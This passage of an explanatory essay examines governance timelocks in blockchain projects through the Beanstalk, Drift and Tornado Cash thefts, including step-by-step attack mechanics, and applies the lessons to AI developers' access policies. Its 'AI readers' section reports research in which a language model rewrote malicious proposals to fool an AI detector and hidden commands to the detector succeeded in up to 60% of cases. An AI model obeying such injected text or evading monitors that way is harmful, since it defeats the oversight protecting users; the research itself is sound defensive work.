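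The reply did not account for the route that the attacker later used. The Silo created Stalk for anyone who made a deposit, so the attacker could borrow tokens and deposit them instead of buying Stalk. The developers said at the town hall that the danger had also grown in the week before the theft. Far more money had flowed into the trading pools, and a larger share of all Beans was there, where an attacker could obtain them quickly.

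On April 12, five days before the theft, a participant in a public question session asked why Beanstalk was not susceptible to flash loans. A developer explained how the project prevented borrowers from manipulating prices, but did not mention votes. Price manipulation was also a real danger, and better known at the time, so the developer may have misunderstood the question.

### The dispute over the audit

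Omniscia finished its audit on April 2, 2022, 15 days before the theft. After the developers responded to its 76 findings, Omniscia (2022) concluded that "no outstanding issues remain within the codebase". After the theft, the firm said that the code in use differed from the code it had audited. According to The Paypers, Omniscia holds that the developers introduced the flash loan vulnerability after the audit.

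The developers rejected this, saying that emergencyCommit had been in the contract since launch and was in the part Omniscia reviewed, which ran up to the seventh improvement proposal. rekt.news also notes that the audit report comments on the voting contract, so Omniscia had evidently looked at it.

Both sides seem to be partly right. The shortcut was old, but the attacker got some of the votes from newer assets. One of the two pools was added with the sixteenth proposal, well after the audited version. The developers acknowledged that the attacker had used newly accepted assets but did not consider them the cause. An auditor who checked emergencyCommit against its intended behaviour would have found that it worked. Finding the flaw required asking how quickly a stranger could obtain two-thirds of the votes, and the answer changed each time the Silo accepted another token.

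Stephens suggests that an automated test during the 24-hour wait could have flagged the attack. A test that simulated a huge borrowed deposit might well have exposed the general weakness, but it could not have examined BIP-18's actual payload because there was no code to run. Stephens also recommends requiring every proposal to point to code already on the blockchain, which would at least have let reviewers read the code.

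### The move to a community multisig

The developers replaced the old voting system rather than restoring it. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) describes the new system, in which members vote off the blockchain and a multisig carries out the result. The multisig was to require approval from five of seven signers at first, and from five of nine before the project reopened. Beanstalk reopened on August 6, 2022.

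The new arrangement combines several of the alternatives above. The vote counts each member's Stalk at the time of the proposal, so a later flash loan adds no voting power. Each signer is supposed to check the proposed code during voting and publish a signed message confirming the review. The signers have to carry out the members' decision, but they can refuse if a flash loan or another attack has distorted the vote.

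It still has no fixed execution delay. A proposal with two-thirds support can pass after 24 hours, as before, and under the design, signers should act "as soon as possible" after a successful vote. The only delay between approval and effect is the time five people take to sign. This delay is enough to defeat a flash loan, but it doesn't guarantee users time to leave.

Users also have to trust the signers, because any five of them can change the contract. The signers are anonymous, even to each other, so that outsiders can't easily bribe or threaten them. The developers chose them and know who they are, but hold at most one key themselves. To discourage the signers from conspiring, the developers' lawyer keeps a list of their names to publish if something happens to the developers. The developers put a hash of the list on the blockchain, so that anyone can check that the published list is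 the original.

Human signers are also slow. According to a later proposal on the voting site Goverland, it is impractical for them to remove vulnerable functions within minutes, which is often all the time between when malicious code appears and when it is used. The proposal was to let a monitoring company, Hypernative, remove most functions automatically when it detected an attack. Beanstalk's documentation describes a more drastic long-term plan to remove governance entirely and take away the multisig's power to change the contract.

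## Emergency routes and the removal of the delay itself

Some good changes are too urgent to wait out a delay. Suppose somebody finds a bug in a lending project that lets anyone withdraw twice what they deposited. The developers write a fix within an hour, but the project has a 48-hour timelock, so the fix sits in the queue while thieves empty the project. Queuing the fix can also reveal the bug, because anyone can compare the queued fix with the code now running and work out where the bug is. If only the developers knew about the bug, thieves could now learn of it two days before the fix takes effect.

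Projects with a delay are therefore under pressure to keep an emergency route, a procedure that lets a change take effect sooner than the ordinary delay allows. Beanstalk's emergencyCommit was one. Many projects give control of this route to a security council, a small group with special powers that usually acts through a multisig. Neodyme, a company that audits blockchain code, says the group should not be too large, because busy members don't want to check every minor upgrade, and during an urgent one a single member could ruin the project by leaking or exploiting the bug being fixed.

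An attacker who gains control of the emergency route doesn't have to wait either. If that route can do everything the ordinary one can, the ordinary delay protects users only from people who can't gain control of the council that runs the emergency route. The exchange Drift had no ordinary route with a delay, because its council could make any administrative change immediately.

### The Drift theft of April 2026

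Drift runs on the Solana blockchain and lets people trade with borrowed money. Its Security Council had five signers and controlled the program's administrator role. The administrator could accept new tokens as collateral, choose where their prices came from and set withdrawal limits.

The thieves spent about six months building relationships with Drift's contributors. Days after the theft, Drift published a background update describing a group that posed as a trading firm and approached contributors at a conference in the autumn of 2025. The group met contributors again in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of its own money. It also shared software with them, and Drift suspects that a code repository infected one contributor's computer and a fake wallet app infected another's. Drift (2026) reported in June that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North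 Korean group.

The thieves wanted signatures they could use later. Choudhury explains in *Inside the Drift Exploit* (2026) that a signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce removes that limit, which is useful for people who sign on an offline device. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), a signer who has approved such a transaction can't withdraw the approval, which stays valid until whoever controls the nonce voids it.

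By March 23, two council members had apparently signed transactions of this kind, believing them to be routine. On March 27, Drift replaced the council's multisig because a member had changed, which made the stored signatures unusable. The new multisig required two of five signatures and had a timelock of zero seconds. Hypernative's *The Drift Exploit* (2026) notes that only one of the five signers had served on the old council. Yet by March 30 the thieves again had two usable signatures. BlockSec suggests that the migration may have helped them, since signers expect unfamiliar administrative requests during a handover.

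At about 16:05 UTC on April 1, a minute after Drift had made a routine test withdrawal, the thieves submitted two stored transactions a couple of seconds apart. The first proposed making one of their addresses Drift's administrator and added one approval. The second added the other approval and carried out the change.

As administrator, the thieves could do the rest without the council. They had already created a worthless token called CVT and traded it among their own wallets to give it a price of about a dollar. Four Pillars, a research firm, found that a single transaction then did the following:

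- it opened a market for CVT with a price feed that the thieves controlled;
- it let CVT count as collateral at the maximum rate;
- it raised the withdrawal limits on five other markets so far that they no longer limited anything.

The thieves deposited hundreds of millions of CVT, borrowed real assets against them and withdrew those assets in 31 transactions.

Most early accounts put the loss at about $285 million, while Drift later listed stolen tokens worth $295.7 million. The lower total seems to leave out the 125,000 SOL (Solana's own currency) on Drift's list, whose value almost exactly equals the difference.

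The accounts disagree more about how quickly the funds were withdrawn. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* and BlockSec both say the 31 withdrawals took about 12 minutes, while Rekt's *Drift Protocol* says 128 seconds. Hypernative says that only about $17.5 million left in the first 12 minutes and most of the rest over the next two hours. But Choudhury places one withdrawal of about $155 million at 16:06:09, within those 12 minutes, and if that time is correct, Hypernative's split is wrong. The thieves seem to have stayed active for longer than 12 minutes, because Four Pillars found their administrator key still in use at 18:05. Drift (2026) says in its recovery plan that it paused the exchange at 18:31:47, nearly two and a half hours after the attack began.

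### Did the old council have a delay?

It is not clear that the March 27 migration removed a delay, although several accounts say it did. TRM Labs writes that the migration created the gap by "eliminating the delay" that would have allowed someone to intervene. Choudhury describes a prior delay of "typically 24 to 72 hours", but this sounds more like common practice than a setting Choudhury had checked. BlockSec, Four Pillars and Rekt report that the new council had zero delay but don't give the old council's delay. Drift's background update and recovery plan don't mention the old setting.

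The old signing threshold is also in dispute. Rekt says it was three of five, which would mean that the migration also made the council easier to capture by lowering the threshold. BlockSec treats the two signatures collected by March 23 as sufficient, which implies that the old threshold was two. Reading the old multisig's settings on the blockchain would presumably settle both questions.

If TRM Labs is right, Drift removed its main protection, the timelock, five days before the theft. Otherwise, Drift set up a new council and passed up the chance to add a delay. Some comparable projects did have delays. Rekt reproduces a comparison, circulated the day after the theft, that lists 12-hour timelocks for the lending projects Jupiter Lend and Kamino and a one-day timelock for a third project, Solstice.

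Even a 12-hour delay would have disrupted the thieves' plan, which relied on approving the transfer and executing it immediately. They would have had to leave an approved transfer of control to an unknown address in the queue overnight, while the other three signers could still see it and the old administrator could still pause the exchange. But someone would still have had to check the queue, and none of these accounts mentions anyone objecting to the zero-second setting during the five days it was visible. Drift has since made reopening conditional on having timelocks, with alerts, for sensitive operations.

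### Why removing a delay needs a delay

Removing a delay needs a delay more than any other change does, because every later change can then take effect without warning. TimelockController applies its current delay to any reduction of that delay, but this rule covers only the setting inside one contract. A migration like Drift's can leave the old timelock set to 48 hours but move control to a new account with no delay, so that the old timelock no longer protects anything.

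If the old account has a delay, it applies to the migration too. But people reading the queue might see only the new owner's address, and would have to look it up to learn that its delay is zero. It is safer to keep the same timelock as the owner permanently and change only who may propose to it, as Compound did when it replaced its voting contract. A program could also refuse any new owner whose delay is below a minimum.

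People also have to read the actual value rather than its description. *Time-locks*, from Squads, which makes the multisig software that Drift used, includes sample code for changing the delay. A comment in the code gives the delay as one minute, but the value is 60 × 60, which is an hour if the unit is seconds. That mistake would make a project's delay longer than intended, but setting one too short would be just as easy and much more dangerous.

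Replacing a program's code can also remove a delay, along with every other rule. On April 1, 2025, someone who had gained control of a privileged account at the payments project UPCX upgraded one of its contracts, then used an administrator's withdrawal function to take about 18.4 million of the project's tokens, worth around $70 million at the time. A cautious project therefore has to treat every upgrade as if it removed the delay.

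Honest people can also press for a shorter delay in a crisis. MakerDAO, the lending project now called Sky, launched a new version in November 2019 with no delay on changes approved by its token holders. In December a developer, Micah Zoltu, warned publicly that anyone who gathered enough voting tokens could immediately take the project's collateral. The token holders adopted a 24-hour delay in February 2020. On March 12 the price of ether fell by more than 40%, and many of the project's loans went bad. The token holders cut the delay to four hours so that they could adjust the project's rules faster.

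Shortening the delay was reasonable in the circumstances, but it went further than the emergency required. MakerDAO needed to change a few financial settings quickly, yet the shorter delay also applied to malicious changes.

### Tighten at once, loosen after a wait

Many projects can avoid that choice by delaying only loosening changes, which widen access or weaken a safeguard. A small group may make tightening changes, which narrow access or strengthen a safeguard, immediately. Tightening by mistake does less harm than loosening by mistake. If a council pauses an exchange over a false alarm, customers lose some hours of trading and the council can lift the pause, but if it wrongly hands over control, the money may be impossible to recover.

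The table applies this rule to Drift.

| Change | Direction | When it could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set the council's delay to zero | Loosening | After the old delay |
| Make a new address the administrator | Loosening | After the delay |
| Accept CVT as collateral | Loosening | After the delay |
| Raise withdrawal limits on five markets | Loosening | After the delay |
| Lower withdrawal limits | Tightening | At once |
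| Pause the exchange | Tightening | At once |

The thieves needed the administrator's role, the new collateral and the higher limits, and the rule would have delayed all three. Drift needed only a pause to stop them, which the rule would not have delayed. This protection would have depended on the program enforcing the rule, rather than leaving it to whoever held the administrator's key.

An AI developer could do the same with its access policy. A single on-call engineer could immediately cut off an account or raise the number of required approvers from one to two. Lowering the number back to one would take seven days, no matter who asked for it.

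ENS, a service that gives blockchain accounts readable names, holds proposals in a timelock after its members vote on them. A security council can cancel a proposal during that delay, and ENS describes the contract the council acts through as able to do nothing else. A thief who captured the council could obstruct the project but could not use the council to take its money.

Somebody still has to decide which changes count as tightening the policy. Software can decide this when a change only adjusts a number, such as a signing threshold or a withdrawal limit, but it can't reliably judge a thousand lines of new code. The safe default is to delay every change unless the system can verify that it only tightens the policy.

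### When a pause locks people out

Whether a change is a restriction or an abuse depends partly on whose access it narrows. Suppose a project's team queues a change that will let it take everyone's deposits in 48 hours, then pauses withdrawals, citing maintenance. The rule allows the pause because it narrows access. Users can see the queued change but can't withdraw their money before it takes effect.

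At an AI developer, a manager could suspend colleagues' accounts on the pretext of a security incident. If those colleagues are the ones who review the queue of pending changes or can veto them, the manager can then wait out the seven days without the scrutiny the delay was meant to allow.

The early *Security Council Charter v0.1* of Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, seems to reflect this. Most role changes took effect without a delay, but removing a sequencer (an operator that puts users' transactions in order) from the approved list required a 14-day wait, the same as an upgrade. Removing an operator literally narrows access, but it could also be a way to push out a rival.

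Fast tightening, such as a pause, should not take away anyone's ability to read the queue, cancel a change or leave. A pause sometimes has to block withdrawals because a thief is using them to take money. In that case, the clock on queued loosening changes should also stop, and resume only when users can leave again. Otherwise, a 47-hour pause during a 48-hour delay would give users only one hour to leave.

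A power to cancel can also lock people out. ENS acknowledges that someone who captured its whole council could cancel every proposal, including any proposal to remove the council's power. To limit this risk, ENS lets anyone remove that power after two years, and the council can't prevent it.

### When the fix has to widen access

Some emergencies need a loosening change. The lending project's bug fix counts as a loosening change because it replaces code, and a program can't distinguish a repair from an upgrade like the one at UPCX. The usual compromise is to pause the project immediately, queue the fix and reopen when it takes effect. That works if people can tolerate two days without the service. A pause is harder to tolerate on an exchange like Drift, where customers who trade with borrowed money may need to close a position while prices are moving.

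A pause doesn't help when the emergency is a lack of access. Suppose an AI developer tightens its policy in a hurry and accidentally shuts its own investigators out of the logs they need to trace an intruder. Restoring last week's policy would widen access, so the rule would delay it for seven days. The company could exempt restoring a recent policy that had already completed its delay, unless that policy was replaced because it was unsafe. It could also give two named investigators access for 24 hours without changing the policy. But if managers can keep renewing such grants, they can in effect loosen the policy without the delay.

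Optimism's early charter applied a 14-day delay to upgrades even when the security council made them in response to an emergency, and the Optimism Foundation could veto them during the delay. Katana, another blockchain network, accepts the risk of a fast route but makes it harder to use. Three of five administrators can propose a critical change, but speeding one up requires ten of the 13 security council members.

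### When one change does both

Drift's migration accidentally improved security by voiding the signatures the thieves had collected, but it also weakened it by bringing in a council that could act without a delay. If Rekt is right about the old signing threshold, the migration also reduced the number of people the thieves had to deceive.

A project can often split such a change and delay only part of it. Drift could have removed the departing member immediately and applied the changes to the new members, the threshold and the delay only after a waiting period. Removing one signer from a two-of-five multisig leaves two of four, which cuts the number of pairs who could approve an action from ten to six. Even this doesn't always tighten security, because the person removed might have been the one most likely to object.

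When the stricter and looser parts of a change are hard to separate, the system can apply the old and new rules together until the delay ends. Suppose an AI developer lets any employee request its unrestricted model with two approvals. It wants to let only the security team request the model, but with one approval. During a seven-day delay, a request would have to come from the security team and have two approvals. The stricter part of the change would take effect immediately while the looser part waited, and nobody would have to decide whether the change tightened the policy overall. But this works only for rules that permit or refuse requests, because a system can't sensibly run two versions of a program's code at once and obey both.

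### Limits on the fast route

A higher signing threshold is the most common limit, but it slows emergency action. ENS suggests requiring four of eight signatures, noting that a high threshold makes members harder to coordinate and a low one leaves the project exposed if a few signers are compromised. It would probably be better to let a few members stop a change but require many to speed one up. Katana's council can do both, and if a veto also takes ten of 13 signatures, four members who are asleep or unwilling can prevent one.

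A project can also restrict what the fast route can do. ENS lists the situations in which its council should act, such as a proposal that benefits only an attacker, and bars the council from proposing anything itself. Applying the list takes judgment, but the contract enforces the council's restriction to cancelling. Code can also limit the size of a change. Hypernative suggests blocking any increase of more than five times in a market's withdrawal limit within 24 hours, and any transaction that changes the limits on more than one market. Drift's thieves raised five markets' limits by at least 20 times in one transaction. Hypernative sells software that enforces such rules, so its confidence that they would have stopped the theft deserves some caution, but a project could write them into its own program. Four Pillars recommends both limits and delays, with a cap on how much a new token can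 count for as collateral and a wait of at least 48 hours for changes of administrator and new markets.

Approvals can also expire automatically. Drift's signers gave their approvals days before the thieves used them, and nobody else could see what they had approved during that time, so the delay helped only the thieves. If the approvals had expired after 90 seconds, the thieves would have had to deceive or impersonate two signers at nearly the same time. Drift has said it will disable durable nonces for its signers. Brooks (2026) reports in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* that Solana's developers have since proposed removing the feature from the whole network in 2027, which would force exchanges and custodians to rethink how they sign offline.

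An emergency change can expire too. A company could let a fast change stand for three days and then restore the old rule unless the ordinary procedure had confirmed the new one. For the change to last, someone other than the people who used the fast route would have to agree that it was necessary. Members can also take powers away from a council that misuses them. For example, Superfluid, a payments project, lets its DAO reduce or abolish its security council's powers by amending its constitution.

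Review discourages people who could lose their jobs and reputations, so it may deter an AI developer's own staff more than it could deter the thieves who stole from Drift. It does little to repair the damage after a theft. A month after its own, Drift had identified four Ethereum wallets holding about $293 million of the proceeds, while the assets left in its program were worth about $3.8 million.

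## Whether anyone reads the queue

A delay helps only if somebody reads the queue, understands what each change would do, and tells a person who can still act. A watcher is a person or program that reads the queue and raises the alarm. Blockchain projects have lost money through failures at each of these steps, even though anyone can read their queues online.

### Changes that nobody saw

Compounder Finance, a project that invested its users' deposits, had a 24-hour timelock when its developers robbed it in late 2020. Rekt's *Compounder Finance* reproduces the findings of a post-mortem by an outside developer and the project's auditor, Solidity Finance. Programs called strategies held the deposits and contained checks that kept the project's team from withdrawing them. After the audit, the developers wrote seven new strategies without those checks and queued the instructions to adopt them.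 After the 24 hours, they used two functions named for recovering stuck tokens to take about $12.5 million.

Solidity Finance called the timelock "public, though clearly unmonitored". The project had cited it as a sign that the team would not steal. Rekt concludes that 24 hours was too short and that such a timelock needs automated alerts. The alerts would probably have mattered more, since a longer delay does little if nobody is watching. But an alert would have shown only that the team was adopting seven new programs. Somebody would still have had to read the code and notice that a few lines were missing.

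At Synthetify, a trading project on Solana, an attacker checked that nobody was watching before stealing from it. Its DAO had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how the attacker bought more tokens than the three largest holders had, then made more than 20 spam proposals over two months. Each was open to a vote for seven days, and only the attacker voted. In October 2023 the attacker hid the theft in another proposal of the same kind. According to Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed*, there were ten identical-looking proposals. Nine were empty, and the tenth sent about $230,000 to the attacker. Blockworks may be counting only the last batch. Synthetify's week was a voting period rather than an execution delay, but a week's execution delay would not have prevented the theft either if nobody had read the queue.

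People can also stop watching once they think they have defeated an attack. In February 2022 somebody proposed to take control of Build Finance, members raised the alarm on the chat service Discord, and the vote failed. The next day the attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again, and this time nobody noticed until the proposal had passed. The attacker made about $470,000. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"* adds that the attacker had disabled the Discord features that would have alerted more members.

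### The Tornado Cash swap

Holders of a token called TORN vote on changes to Tornado Cash, the service that Beanstalk's attacker used to hide the stolen ether. Each proposal includes the address of a program. If the vote passes, the governance contract runs whatever code is at that address, with all of the contract's powers.

In May 2023 the voters approved a program whose proposer said it used the same logic as an earlier, legitimate proposal. The only difference was an added function, emergencyStop, which could delete the program. Anyone could read that function before the vote, but its name made it sound like a safety feature.

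The security blogger 0xvj explains what the attacker did with it. Ethereum calculates the address of a new contract, so the same inputs always give the same address. With a method called CREATE, the inputs are the creator's address and a running count of the contracts it has created. With another method, CREATE2, they are the creator's address, a number the creator chooses, and the new contract's creation code. The attacker combined the two:

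1. A factory contract used CREATE2 to create another contract, the deployer.
2. The deployer used CREATE to create the harmless-looking program, which the voters approved.
3. The attacker called emergencyStop to delete the approved program, then deleted the deployer as well, which reset its running count.
4. The factory used CREATE2 with the same inputs to recreate the deployer at its old address.
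5. The deployer, with its count back at the start, used CREATE to put different code at the approved address.
6. The attacker carried out the approved proposal, and the governance contract ran the new code.

Neither method alone would normally have been enough to reuse the address. CREATE would have produced a new address because the count had increased, and CREATE2 would have produced one because the code was different.

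The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the DAO. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) cites an analyst who found that the attacker took 483,000 TORN and sold 379,000 of them for about $680,000 in ether. OpenZeppelin (2023) puts the theft at about $750,000 and notes that the attacker later made an unexpected proposal to hand control back.

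Programs that change in this way are called metamorphic contracts. They became possible with an Ethereum upgrade in February 2019, according to the 2024 study *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*. The study notes that deleting a contract also erases its stored data, which is a drawback for honest developers. This did not hinder the attacker, because a proposal has no stored data worth keeping. Ethereum largely prevented such changes in March 2024 by limiting deletion to contracts created in the same transaction, but there are many other ways to change what a reviewed proposal will do.

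### What a queue entry has to fix

A hash of the queued instruction, like the one TimelockController stores, would not have exposed the swap, because the instruction named the same address before and after. Reviewers can rely on what they read only if the published entry fixes everything that will run, including its dependencies. A project could record a hash of the code at every address a change will use, recompute the hashes when the delay ends, and refuse to run the change if any differ.

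The approved code may also call other programs. Neodyme's *How to Hack a DAO* tells reviewers to be suspicious of a proposal that calls a program that can be upgraded or has no published source code. Even an upgrade that looks honest can be unsafe. On Solana, the new code waits in a temporary account until the upgrade takes effect, and the proposer can alter it after the vote unless they have given up control of that account.

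The order of the steps matters too. In Neodyme's example, a DAO has 1,000 tokens, and A, B, C and the treasury hold 250 each. A proposes to create 1,000 more for each of them, which would leave everyone's share unchanged. The others read the proposal correctly and agree. But it consists of four separate transactions that don't have to run together, and A runs only the first. A now has 1,250 of 2,000 tokens, or 62.5%, and can immediately pass a new proposal to create 20,000 tokens for A alone.

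Some amounts can't be fixed in advance. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a transfer whose amount depends on a price at execution. The queue entry can't give the exact amount, but it can include a maximum.

An AI developer could easily queue a change with the same weakness. Suppose an entry gives everyone in a group called "evaluation leads" access to the unrestricted model. The group has four trustworthy members when the reviewers look it up. On the sixth day, a manager adds two more people through the ordinary staff directory, which has no delay, and on the seventh day all six get access. The entry should either list the four names or apply to a group whose membership changes are subject to the same delay.

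### Warnings that did not lead to action

In September 2021 an attacker bought 4% of Yuan Finance's governance tokens and passed a proposal that transferred control to the attacker's own contract. The attacker then created an essentially unlimited number of new tokens and exchanged them for other currencies worth about $280,000. The project's original developers could veto any proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the veto stopped later attempts to take the treasury, but Pahari and colleagues point out that nobody used it against the proposal that succeeded.

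Neither account explains why. The developers may have missed the proposal, misread it, or hesitated, so the case is weaker evidence of a failure to act than it first appears. Pahari and colleagues conclude that veto holders have to know about every open vote and recognize a malicious one before it takes effect.

People clearly noticed the first attack on Indexed Finance in November 2023, some days before the one that ended in a payment to the attacker. A founder publicly asked members to vote against the attacker's proposal. While voting was still open, the attacker sold the tokens used to make the proposal, which under the project's rules allowed anyone to cancel it. Nobody did, perhaps because nobody realized they could, and the members defeated it only narrowly. An alert about an attack is therefore more useful if it also includes who can stop the attack, how, and by when.

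Solidity Finance told CoinDesk that it had found Compounder's timelocked contract in mid-November and warned the project's developers, who were planning the theft. It also put its concern in the audit report, but users kept depositing money.

The response at Loot, another DAO, went better. According to a timeline published by BlockSec, a security vendor, its monitoring software detected the attack at 13:51 on January 5, 2024, when it flagged a proposal to take all 477 ether in the treasury. The company tried to reach the project through various channels and posted a public warning at 14:48. By 15:42 it was working with the project's main contributors, and the proposal failed on January 10. Getting the right people together took nearly two hours, which was fine with almost five days left but would have been too slow for an attack that takes minutes. BlockSec is describing its own success,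 but the proposal and its defeat are public.

### A survey of 28 attacks

Most of these cases come from a survey by Feichtinger and colleagues, who looked for attacks in papers, audits, news articles, blog posts and tweets, and asked experts for more. They found 28 real incidents on four blockchains and sorted them by method. Eight incidents combined several methods, so the counts for each method add up to more than 28.

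| Method | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Getting control of enough tokens | 14 | Yuan Finance |
| Exploiting people or the websites they use | 9 | Tornado Cash |
| Exploiting flaws in code | 9 | The DAO, 2016 |
| Paying for votes | 4 | Venus, 2021 |

Disguised proposals and spam both belong to the second row. The survey attributes disguises like the one at Tornado Cash to a general weakness, the lack of any guarantee that a proposal's description matches its code. Audits rarely check whether the two match. Almost all the serious problems auditors found were flaws in code, while most real attacks exploited people or money.

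The sample includes failed attacks and a few accidents, and only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote about. The share of attacks that involve deception also depends heavily on the definition of deception. Cai and colleagues count at least 33 documented attacks and find that a mismatch between description and effect was central to 26 of them, with losses of about $201 million. Beanstalk presumably accounts for most of that sum, if they use the $182 million figure.

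### Simulating the effect

A watcher can see what a change does, without relying on the proposer's description, by running it on a copy of the blockchain. Cai and colleagues built a system that does this while voting is still open. It copies the blockchain as it stood just after the proposal was submitted. On the copy, it makes past voters vote in favour, moves the clock past the delay and carries out the change. It then lists every transfer of money and change of permissions. This worked for 89% of 10,190 proposals that Ethereum DAOs had carried out.

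The list can expose a lie that few voters would find in the raw code. At Fei DAO, a proposal described a sale of 34,038 tokens for about $94,000 and closely resembled an earlier sale that members had approved. In the simulation, the proposal sold no tokens and made the attacker's address the administrator of one of the project's contracts.

It matters who runs the simulation. The voting website Tally can show a simulated result, but Cai and colleagues note that the proposer supplies it. Even a neutral website can mislead people by accident. From April 30 to August 19, 2021, a bug in Tally recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour, and users didn't notice because the transactions they signed were hard to read.

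Simulation would not have caught every theft described here. At Tornado Cash, a simulation during the vote would have run the harmless code, because the attacker had not yet replaced it. A simulation is reliable only if the queue entry also locks the code that will run. At Compounder, a simulation would have shown the project adopting seven programs and no money moving, because the developers took the money in later transactions. A watcher also has to consider what somebody could do next with the powers a change gives them.

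### AI readers

A list of effects still has to be compared with the description, and most recent work uses a language model for this. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) describes an earlier automated check, which extracted the intended actions from the description and looked for them in the code. Cai and colleagues instead gave a model the description and the simulated effects. They tried several methods on 144 proposals that experts had labelled. The table gives the results for a simple keyword search and for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

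| Method | Mismatches caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any function whose name is not in the description | 97.7% | 60.6% |
| Ask the model whether the proposal hides anything | 46.6% | 61.2% |
| Make the model quote the text that justifies each action | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Also require an explicit address, amount or named operation for risky actions | 100% | 79.3% |

When asked for an overall judgment, the model accepted vague wording and missed more than half of the mismatches. A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, caught only 35.1% when asked directly, but 85.7% when it had to justify each action separately. On a larger set of 3,864 proposals, the full system caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its flags were correct.

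A mismatch is usually the result of carelessness rather than attempted theft. The system flagged 671 of the 10,190 proposals. The researchers found clear malicious intent in 69 of them and sloppy descriptions in 475, and could not settle the rest. Because only about one flag in ten was clearly malicious, a reviewer who gets used to dismissing flags may not look closely at the ones that matter. Some descriptions were nearly empty. One Aggregated Finance proposal that moved a large sum passed with only the letter "a" as its description.

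Attackers can also word their descriptions to fool the detector. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 84 malicious descriptions to get past the detector without alerting voters, with another model standing in for the voters. It succeeded about 30% of the time when given the detector's exact instructions and about 20% when given only the general method. A real attacker with a copy of the detector could do better by testing drafts privately and submitting only one that passes. Hiding commands to the detector in a description worked in up to 60% of cases, but in only 4% after the researchers marked the description as untrusted text.

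An attacker who accurately describes a harmful change would pass a test of this kind. In March 2026 someone spent $1,808 on tokens of the lending project Moonwell and submitted a proposal titled "Protocol Recovery – Admin Migration", which would have given the proposer's contract control of seven lending markets. The title described the change fairly but not its purpose. According to MEXC, the security company Blockful recognized the attack because the contract already contained the transactions needed to empty the markets.

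Other researchers have tested whether AI agents can vote. *DAO-AI* (2025) describes a system that reads a proposal, the forum debate, the voting so far and the results of past proposals, then recommends a vote with reasons. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review, reports that Capponi and colleagues ran agents on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and found that the agents largely agreed with the human outcomes. This is encouraging for routine proposals, but agreement with voters is the wrong test for a watcher. A watcher is most useful when voters are about to make a mistake, as they did when they approved the Tornado Cash proposal.

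Writing plain-language summaries is probably a better use of these models for now. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) mentions systems that summarize proposals for particular groups of members. A summary based on the simulated effects, such as "this makes a new address the administrator; the description does not mention it", would let many more people understand an entry. A summary based on the proposer's description would repeat any false claims in it.

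### Why each watcher leaves it to others

Suppose 1,000 users each have $2,000 in a project, and one queued change in 1,000 is a theft that would take everything. Checking a change properly takes an hour. If one user's check would stop the theft, each check saves the users a combined $2,000 on average, which is clearly worth an hour. But the user who does the checking spends the whole hour and gets only $2 of that benefit, which is not worth it to them.

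Adding watchers can make the queue less likely to be read, because each has more reason to assume that somebody else has already looked. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, voters used an average of only 5% of all tokens in recent votes. Some holders may read without voting, but probably not many. Neodyme observes that voters often skim a proposal or copy other people's votes, so a proposal may win a large majority even if few voters have read it carefully.

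A watcher who finds an attack may profit more from staying silent than from reporting it. Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO* describes how the first attack on Indexed Finance became public. Somebody following the neglected project saw the malicious proposal and demanded a share of the money in return for silence. The watcher alerted a former contributor only after the attacker apparently refused, and the contributor then told 30,000 followers. If the attacker had agreed, the project might have lost its last $90,000.

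A project can pay for reports of real attacks, as Risy DAO did when Cai and colleagues reported a problem. But a watcher paid only through rewards earns nothing in months when every change is harmless, and the project has to deny rewards to people who submit malicious proposals in order to report them. A regular fee gives the watcher a reason to keep reading. If the project's managers pay the fee, the watcher may report only to them, so the contract should require the watcher to warn users too.

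AI readers make the first review cheaper. Cai and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4o pass at less than two cents per proposal. The users in the example could easily afford that, but they would still need a person to examine the flags and contact whoever can cancel the change.

At an AI developer, the reader may have even less to gain, because the harm from a bad policy change could fall mostly on people outside the company. The company should therefore name people to read each entry and give them working time to do it. Two readers could record their conclusions separately before comparing them, so that neither can rely on the other. The company could also require both to confirm that they have read a change that loosens the policy before it takes effect. The change would then stay blocked if either reader failed to respond, which could also hold up legitimate work.

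### Keeping the queue readable

Even conscientious reviewers can face a queue that is too long to read. If a company queues 200 policy edits a week and each takes ten minutes to check, one reader needs about 33 hours to check them all. If only ten of those edits loosen the policy, listing them separately lets the reader check them in less than two hours. The sorting has to be automatic, because an attacker who can label their own change will label it routine.

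Some DAOs limit how many proposals one account may have open at once. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by cancelling a proposal, moving the tokens to another account and starting again. A limit on the whole queue is harder to evade, but somebody could fill the queue with trivial changes to keep out a necessary one. A limit per person, with no limit on changes that tighten security, seems safer for a company that knows who its employees are. Some projects are also trying voting on fixed dates, such as once a month, so members know when to pay attention.

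Alerts should come from the timelock rather than from the website where people usually submit proposals. In December 2023, someone attacking Kleros, a project that settles disputes, submitted a malicious list of transactions through a custom program, most likely to avoid setting off notifications. Members found it anyway and stopped it with a counter-proposal. Alerts should also reach people through more than one channel, since the person who attacked Build Finance needed to disable only Discord. None of the 26 DAOs in the survey's risk analysis appeared to have a more reliable way to reach their members than X, Telegram and Discord.

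To test whether anyone reads its queue, a project can do what Synthetify's attacker did and queue a harmless change. It can make the change look suspicious, tell only the person who will cancel it, and measure how long a warning takes to reach somebody with the power to stop it. If that takes three days, a two-day delay is too short, and if no warning comes, a longer delay will not help until somebody starts reading the queue.

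## What objectors can do before a change takes effect

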